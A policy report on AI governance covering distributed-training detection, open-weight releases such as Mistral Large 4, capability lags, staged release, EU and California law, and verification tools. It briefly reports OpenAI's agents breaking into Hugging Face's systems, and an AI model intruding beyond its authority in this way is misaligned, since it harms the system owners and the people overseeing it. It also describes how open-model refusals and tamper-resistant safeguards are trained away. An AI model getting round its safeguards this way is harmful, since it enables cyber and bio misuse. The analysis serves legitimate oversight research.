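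Rahman is more hopeful that location checks on a high enough share of chips would prevent distributed training, because the authorities could track down the sites and would be alerted if many chips went silent. He is right about silent chips, and a distributed run is easier to detect than a concentrated one because it needs more chips in total. But a developer that owns or rents its chips lawfully has no need to silence them, so the regulator could find every site and still not know which ones to visit.

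Random inspections would help a little. If inspectors visit 50 of the 1,000 sites, each hidden site has a 95 percent chance of escaping, and the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

They would then have to recognize what they had found, since one site's share of the run may look like a small company training its own model. If they did, the site's records might lead them to the other sites.

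Information about who works with whom would make a map of chip locations far more useful. It could come from customer records that show a common owner, a registry of chip sales, a cloud provider's traffic data, or an employee. If 20 sites turn out to have the same owner, location reports can confirm how many chips each site has and whether any have moved.

Hardware might one day supply some of this information, for instance through the encrypted links between chips that O'Gara and colleagues propose. Rahman describes a related mechanism, the fixed set, which would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman says it would directly block the exchanges that DiLoCo needs, but that seems too optimistic. Low-communication methods are designed to work without fast links between sites, and a chip that could send nothing over a slow connection would be useless for most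 honest work. A fixed set could limit the size of each group, but the regulator would still need evidence from outside the chips to find out whether several groups were training the same model.

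## What can be controlled once model weights are published?

On October 29, 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the company trained the model for three more weeks after its preview. Location checks and meters on Mistral's chips could have shown where the company trained the model and perhaps how much compute it used, but they can't show who has a copy now.

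Mistral also cannot get the copies back. It could delete the file from Hugging Face, but everyone who has downloaded it can keep it and pass it on at almost no cost. A 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. That fits on a cheap hard drive and takes about 80 minutes to download at one gigabit a second. The abilities a developer permanently gives up include detecting misuse, controlling who has access, repairing weak safeguards and withdrawing the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

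Chip controls can still affect which models developers publish next. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the Beijing company behind the open GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If so, the pressure on rented compute has delayed new releases, but it can't affect the GLM models people have already downloaded.

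### What it takes to run and adapt the model

Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialized parts that uses only a few at a time. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that each step uses four of 128 experts plus one shared expert, so about 52 billion of the model's trillion parameters are active. The hardware needs enough memory for all the parameters, but only the active ones add to the arithmetic.

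At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 1 to 1.05 trillion parameters should take 500 to 525 GB. The actual file is larger, presumably because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. Mistral recommends four Nvidia B200s or B300s to run the model, and a standard AI server holds eight. An older server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so the file would just fit but leave little room for users' conversations.

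Adapting the model can take more memory than running it, because training has to store more than the weights. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, retraining every weight takes about 16 terabytes, or roughly 90 B200s. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, needs far less memory, and one eight-GPU server is probably enough.

The table compares these needs with the remote-access rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP. It treats every chip as a B200, which has about 36,000 TPP. Lautier puts the number of chips used for training at 3,800.

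| Task | Chips | TPP | Share of the rule's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 3,800 | 137 million | 1,140% |
| Retrain every weight | About 90 | 3.2 million | 27% |
| Fine-tune with LoRA | 8 | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| Run the 4-bit version | 4 | 144,000 | 1.2% |

A restricted customer could run 83 copies of the model in a foreign data center without reaching the limit. The rule makes it hard for that customer to train such a model but does almost nothing to stop it from using one someone else has published.

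Fine-tuning takes very little arithmetic as well. By the formula for training compute, a fine-tune on a billion tokens needs about

6 × 5.2 × 10^10 × 10^9 ≈ 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

Eight B200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could finish in 12 hours. At $2 per H100-hour, the same work would cost about $430. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, it took 20,000 times as much arithmetic and would take the same eight chips 27 years. Mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently than this, so the real times would be longer, but their ratio would be similar.

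Some open models are harder to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Even 64 B200s would be less than a fifth of the rule's limit, though few individuals could afford them. The start-up Unsloth has compressed Mistral Large 4 to as little as 233 GB, small enough for an expensive desktop computer, but nobody has published how much quality the model loses. Smaller models also keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

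### How far behind are the open models?

If the best open models stay months behind the best closed ones, defenders have those months to prepare for each new ability before anyone can use it without safeguards. Several groups have tried to measure this delay.

Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete, is close to Epoch's.

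To test hacking skills, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models from February. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

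The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the newer model and estimated the gap separately for general ability and hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported Epoch's result for the next version, GLM-5.3.

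| Test | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Best available | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, general ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, September 2026 | Best available | 4.4 |
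| Barry, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The results depend a lot on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 91 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. The best models now get nearly all the GPQA questions right, so that test hardly distinguishes between them. Developers also can't tune their models to the private test, because they haven't seen it. Estimates based only on famous public benchmarks therefore probably overrate open models.

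These figures show no clear trend. In AISI's series, the gap in hacking skills narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the top of that range, but it comes from a different set of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap might grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to distill. This forecast is for Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones.

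The average also doesn't show sudden jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in July and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, released later that month, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

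A user can sometimes make up part of the gap by using more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Open models are cheap enough for this to be practical. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but its user could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

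Someone with little hardware can run only weaker open models. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind. Most people can use the strongest open models only on someone else's computers.

### The argument over openness

Open-weight models are useful to people whose needs closed models meet poorly. A hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient records to an outside company. A business can adapt one and rely on it for years, because no provider can change it or switch it off. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's work on how models represent information internally.

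Defenders can use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since a company with skilled security staff gains a lot from a cheap model it can use without restrictions, but organizations without such staff still face attackers who use open models and get little help from those models in defending themselves.

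The argument about competition is partly commercial and partly about influence. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of building expensive frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Mozilla counted eight open models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Closed models had earned 96 percent of the revenue there in mid-2025. If American and European companies stopped publishing their weights, many of those developers would presumably use Chinese models, and Western governments would have even less influence over the models' safeguards.

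Outsiders can test a published model as much as they like, but they usually can't check what went into it. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the company can't take them back if they prove dangerous, whereas it can still publish private weights later if they prove harmless. Most models can't do anything terrible, and keeping them private would lose the benefits of publication for nothing. But when nobody is sure what a model can do, waiting a few months does little harm compared with permanently releasing a dangerous one.

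### What does one more open model add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. For example, publishing a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk of burglary, since the instructions are already in libraries and online videos.

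To estimate the risk a published model adds, an analyst has to specify the threat, such as email fraud, and work out how much of that harm people can already do with search engines, closed models and existing open ones. The analyst then considers which defenses exist, what the new model would add, and how easily defenders could respond to that added risk. The analyst also has to state any uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left out some of the steps, often the comparison with what was already available.

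Mistral concedes that Mistral Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at. But Mistral also published scores from an index that measures how well models find, reproduce and fix software flaws. Mistral Large 4 scored 51 percent, below two Chinese open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56 percent) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57 percent). Attackers could therefore already download a model slightly better at these tasks. The release's marginal risk for hacking looks small, though the average score may hide particular skills in which Mistral's model is stronger.

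The marginal test's weakness is that its baseline keeps moving. If each new open model raises the risk of some harm by 5 percent over the last one, every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet after 15 releases the risk has doubled. Developers can also excuse a release by pointing to a competitor about to publish something similar. A regulator could avoid both problems by measuring against a fixed date or by adding an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. The marginal test is still useful for showing that a particular fear is exaggerated, but it shouldn't be the only test.

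### Testing what others could turn the model into

Testing a model with its safeguards on is reasonable for a closed model but not enough for an open one, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it, remove its refusals and connect it to other software. It is more useful to ask what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, a question Goemans and colleagues pose in general terms.

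Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, its open model of August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could be made in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model search the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a programming environment. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk. The altered version was slightly better at biology than existing open models but didn't substantially advance what was available.

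This is the right kind of test, and few published evaluations have gone as far. But OpenAI ran it on its own product, and a later attacker may have better methods or data. An evaluation on release day also can't cover tools that don't exist yet.

Government tests have been more independent but less aggressive. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its built-in safeguards and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. AISI says it didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models. Both sets of results probably understate what a determined person with the weights could do.

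Refusal rates are an especially poor guide. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests in three public test sets, and that Kimi K3 refuses 94 percent. Yet in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), The Decoder reports, Kimi K3 helped with attack development without objecting. GLM-5.2 similarly refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten practical tasks that involved building attacks. The refusal tests mostly measure how a model responds when users make their malicious intent obvious. Even a perfect score would mean little for an open model, since someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away.

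### Safeguards that might survive publication

Some researchers remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't easily provide information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough experiment of this kind, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filter used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

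The filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. They withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

The experiment is encouraging, but attacking the safeguard took very little compute. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on one H100. The safeguard depends on good data on the subject being hard to find, which may stop an amateur but not a state laboratory. The researchers also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if it is included in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well on a model with a trillion parameters.

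Filtering dangerous material out of training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about enhancing viruses without making its model worse at unrelated tasks such as writing business letters. But finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it, so a developer that removed all of that knowledge would have a model that is poor at programming, which many customers pay for.

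Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make the safeguards hard to remove by further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. Their model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this defense and a similar one could fail after modest changes to the test conditions. A safeguard has to hold against every method people may try in the years after release, but its designers can test only a few. For now, developers should treat tamper resistance as a way to make misuse harder and assume that a skilled attacker will defeat it.

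### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. During the first stage, it can watch for misuse, correct weaknesses and still change its mind about publishing. Mistral took this approach with Large 4. Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* reports that users could access the October 6 preview only through a public service with protections switched on, while Mistral worked with trusted partners and governments. The weights were to follow in about three weeks, after safety tests.

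But Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who evaluated the preview therefore tested a weaker model than the one Mistral published. Staged release works best if the developer freezes the model first, or at least repeats the important tests on the final version.

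Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 was even tighter. It launched the model on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. Eleven days was enough for the British and American institutes to produce a preliminary assessment, but hardly enough for anyone to act on it. Moonshot then published the weights, although the institutes had found that the safeguards didn't prevent offensive work. A testing period informs the public, but governments gain control from it only if somebody has the power to delay the release.

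### What the law requires of developers and hosts

The EU's AI Act applies to open models but places fewer requirements on some of them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to meet requirements including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, which for an open model matters only until publication.

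Mistral Large 4 may be above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. With 52 billion active parameters, it would have reached the threshold if its original training used about 32 trillion tokens. That training would take about five weeks on 3,800 B200s running at 40 percent of peak speed. Both the token count and the hardware are plausible for a model of this kind, but news.at notes that Mistral doesn't state in its documents how it classifies the model.

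Mistral may not qualify for the lighter treatment anyway. Its license lets people use, modify and build products with the model, but companies need a separate agreement to sell access to it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a requirement like this makes a model ineligible for the open-source exemption.

The Act does less to control what happens after publication. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the billion-token fine-tune described earlier uses less than a six-thousandth of that threshold. The threshold exempts thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless reasons, but also almost anyone who removes a safeguard. The Commission can order a developer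 to withdraw or recall a model, which would remove it from official download pages but would not delete existing copies.

California's SB 53, the most important American state law on the subject, has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not forbid publishing weights, and it currently affects few open models, if any. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a twentieth of California's threshold and around half of Europe's. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open models either.

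Companies that host open models are a more promising target for new rules. They run a published model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can monitor requests, filter answers and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. Many users of a model as large as Kimi K3 have to go through such a host. Developers already set commercial terms for hosts. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. A law could attach safety duties to the same businesses. The AI Act and SB 53 put their duties mainly on the model's developer, not on a host that only sells access to it.

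Rules for hosts would catch careless and opportunistic users, who are probably the majority, but not someone who rents a bare server and installs the model there. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 for its evaluation, and to the cloud company CAISI would have looked like any other customer running inference. Four B200s are also too few to trigger any proposed reporting rule. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would cover a very large number of ordinary businesses.

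### Reducing the harm itself

Governments can make a published model less useful for causing harm even if the law can't stop people from getting it. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience and see it as a complement to rules on models and cloud computing. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier and keeping vaccine production ready. These measures also help against dangers unrelated to AI, so they're worthwhile even if the fears about open models turn out to be exaggerated.

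In computer security, the most useful change may be installing fixes faster. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the code shows a careful reader where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can't take GLM-5.3 away from people who have downloaded it, but it could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

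A lead of four to seven months for closed models gives the maker of a browser that updates itself enough time to protect it, particularly if the maker can use the best closed models to find the flaws first. That lead is much too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment, and even less adequate for a country that has to build a vaccine factory.

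## What can be learned without the chip's help, and how do the tools combine?

A data center needs imported hardware, a building, a lot of electricity and people to run it. These leave evidence that doesn't depend on reports from the chips, so it can also reveal smuggled, older or Chinese-made chips that send no reports. Most of this evidence helps find large sites but shows little about what goes on inside them.

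### Registries and import records

A proposed chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and require owners to report when they sell, move or scrap one. Rahman thinks it would work especially well against training spread over many small sites, since that takes more chips. But a registry that started now would miss many older chips that have already been sold, and newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips in one run.

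A cluster registry would require owners to declare any group of chips above a certain size. Proposed thresholds vary widely. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule used 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which only a few sites could reach. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set the threshold at 16 H100s, about 6,300 times lower. Rahman would also count memory, with a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that adding the memory threshold would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

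Some owners, such as armies, would refuse to give an exact address for their chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for a chip instead of where it is. A known institution, such as a government, would take public responsibility for the chip and have to account for it when asked.

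Existing import records revealed the size of the purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company. To get better records, Malaysia is considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027. The GPU disclosure would cover only chips under American export controls, so an operator that used only Huawei chips would not have to declare any.

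A count at the border also records only the chips that enter the country. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some companies had rented space in data centers there, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). To catch this, officials would have to compare the import count with a later count on site. They would also need serial numbers, because otherwise a company could replace the re-exported chips with the same number of older ones. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

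The disclosures he has described would not reveal the users either. In November 2026 his ministry had no details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that operators had never had to disclose this and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out space and power for other companies' servers, and may know little about who uses those servers.

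### What an electricity bill shows

Utilities meter every large data center, so the basic records exist in almost every country. How much they reveal depends on the size of the cluster. Assume that an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling:

| Group of chips | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, typical for a frontier developer | 140 megawatts |
| 758 H100s, just over the remote-access rule's limit | 1.1 megawatts |
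| 16 H100s, the proposed treaty's limit | 22 kilowatts |

A grid operator would almost certainly notice the first group. The middle group is hard to spot inside a larger site, and the last needs no more power than a small workshop. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), which averages about 200 megawatts each. A rental at the rule's limit would be about half a percent of that average.

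Electricity records are most useful for finding undeclared sites, but they can also show when a data center uses too little power for the chips its owner has imported. If a company imports 10,000 H100s, which need about 14 megawatts, but its data center never draws more than 5, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. A draw of 14 megawatts is much weaker evidence that the chips are there, since other machines use electricity too. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's view that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone.

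Monthly totals also give almost no information about what the chips are computing. Distinguishing training from inference requires far more frequent power measurements, taken by a meter installed close to the chips.

### Satellite images and site visits

Commercial satellites can photograph a data center from the start of construction, and Rahman considers frontier-scale sites impossible to hide because of their size and power needs. Images can show the building, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation, but not the tenants. They can't identify small sites, which look like any other office or warehouse. A government might also build underground or underwater, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that few contractors can do such work, and that each is another company whose staff might reveal the project.

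Inspectors can count the chips, read serial numbers and have each chip sign a challenge on the spot. They don't need to check every chip. If 5 percent of the declared chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Two practices of the International Atomic Energy Agency would also suit data centers. The agency checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms, and it leaves cameras that show signs of any tampering.

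A visit reveals less about the users, who may be thousands of kilometers away. Commerce Department officials inspected Megaspeed's site in June 2025, and a year and a half later the public still didn't know who had used its chips. Inspection is also impractical when sites are small and numerous, unless other evidence suggests which ones to visit. Rahman recommends visiting all suspected sites at once, because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

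The usual model for a treaty is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that the other side suspects. Rahman cites as precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities under the New START treaty. The treaty allowed each side at most 18 inspections a year, and the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Rahman therefore overstates the record a little when he says that the two countries inspected each other 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The precedent still shows that rivals can accept inspections of very sensitive sites, at least while relations are tolerable.

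Inspecting chips is less sensitive than inspecting missiles, because a visitor learns little by walking past a rack of chips. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments not to put AI hardware next to weapons or advanced factory equipment, because doing so would give them a good reason to refuse inspectors entry.

### Monitoring inside the building

A monitor inside a data center can see far more than an internet company outside it, which sees mostly encrypted traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "network taps", separate devices that would record a random sample of the data passing between servers. An inspector could then check whether the sample fits the work the operator declared. A second set of devices would measure power use, to check whether the chips were doing more than the declared jobs required.

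Engineers can add these devices to existing hardware and design them purely for security, which is an advantage over a meter on the chip. But nobody has built such a system for a treaty. To capture all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign equipment that is proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps farther away are easier to install, but they capture only part of the traffic and need the key if the data is encrypted. The most precise version would require a device for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work. Operators will also worry that the devices are spying tools, so both sides would have to inspect their design and manufacture.

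Harack and colleagues suggest hardware that would encrypt outgoing weights with two keys, one from the developer and one from the inspector. The developer couldn't use the model outside the data center until the inspector had finished testing it and released the second key. This would give the inspector control over when a model leaves, which hardly any other tool offers. But it depends on hardware security that doesn't yet exist, and it wouldn't stop outsiders from using the model's answers to copy it. After the inspector releases the key, the developer can send the weights anywhere.

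### People who know

Developing a large AI model takes many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists leave out most of the people who build and repair the data centers. Some of these workers would know things that no sensor can detect, for example that a customer is using a false name.

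The chance that somebody speaks up rises quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. With 10 people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10,

and with 200 people it is 0.87. In practice they won't decide independently, since a loyal or frightened team may all keep quiet. But the sum shows why whistleblowing works better against a scheme with many sites and staff than against a small front company. It may also work less well in future, if AI systems take over much of the engineering.

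Rewards could make insiders more likely to report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by the time Rahman wrote in May 2026, would create a similar scheme for chip exports, with anonymous reporting to the Bureau of Industry and Security. At the SEC's rates, a $100 million fine would earn an informant at least $10 million, which might well persuade a warehouse manager to report seeing someone swap the labels on a shipment. Rahman wants a parallel scheme for unauthorized training runs, but that would first require a law forbidding them.

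Such a scheme needs very little preparation because it requires no new hardware. It works less well across borders. An American agency can pay an informant in Johor but can't easily protect one from a Malaysian employer, let alone from a hostile government.

Harack and colleagues consider whether whistleblowing would work against a government that is hiding a secret project. Employees might enter a neutral room one at a time and each answer a single yes-or-no question, with only the total count of answers going to the other side. The government could still hide the project from everyone in the scheme, choose staff for their loyalty, or threaten their families beforehand. The report concludes that whistleblowing is useful in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for armies or secret government projects. Formal interviews have much the same limits, because their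 value depends on how well people lie.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and follow money without anyone's permission, including the hundreds of millions of dollars that a big hidden run would require for hardware. They already do this work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But other countries can't easily check an agency's claims, and the agency may not want to reveal how it knows.

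### Rahman's ranking

Rahman rates six countermeasures against distributed training, first for use against companies and other non-state groups and then for use against governments.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
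| Memory limit on undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet companies | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measured detection rates, but the general pattern is convincing. Nothing rates "high" against a state, which can control the staff, the building and perhaps the chip factory, and the rejected measures are the ones that affect millions of ordinary internet users.

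The registry's "high" rating seems a little overstated, since a developer that lawfully rents chips at several sites would not stand out. The rating makes more sense for a private group that has to buy its own chips in secret.

### Which tool answers which question?

The table rates each kind of tool on the five questions about a chip. "Strong" means the tool could settle the question alone for the chips it covers, and "partial" means the tool would need other evidence. The ratings for proposed tools assume that engineers get them to work.

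| Tool | Status | Where is the chip? | Who uses it? | For what? | With which others? | Where does the model go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Prototype | Strong | None | None | None | None |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use | Partial | None | Partial | None | None |
| Chip or cluster registry | Proposed | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Import and power records | In use | Partial | None | None | None | None |
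| Satellite images | In use | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Site inspections | In use | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Workload classification | Tested | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| On-chip meters | Proposed | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Proofs of training | Research | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Confidential computing | In use for privacy | None | None | Partial | None | Partial |
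| Licenses that expire | Proposed | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Sealed guard processor (flexHEG) | Proposed | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Limits on links between chips | Proposed | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Network taps in the building | Proposed | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Know-your-customer checks | Partly in use | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
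| Providers' reports of large jobs | Proposed | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| AI companies' checks on accounts | In use | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Intelligence work | In use | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staged release and rules for hosts | Partly in use | None | Partial | None | None | Partial |
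| Model tests, data filtering and tamper resistance | Tested | None | None | None | None | None |

Only the location column has a "strong" rating. The last row is empty because the measures for open models aim to reveal or limit what a model can do, whoever has it. Human sources can help with every question, but nobody can count on having them.

A careful violator will look for whatever the tools check least well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this point about its own design, which splits verification into separate goals, such as checking declared work and finding undeclared chips. The chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance for the goal the system serves worst. A government that can already locate chips through timed replies and inspections gains little from a third method if a restricted customer can rent the chips.

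### Three checks are better than one if they are independent

Within a single column, several weak tools can add up to a good one. Suppose that three checks on hidden customers catch 50, 40 and 30 percent of cases. If they are independent, a customer escapes all three with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they catch

1 − 0.21 = 79 percent.

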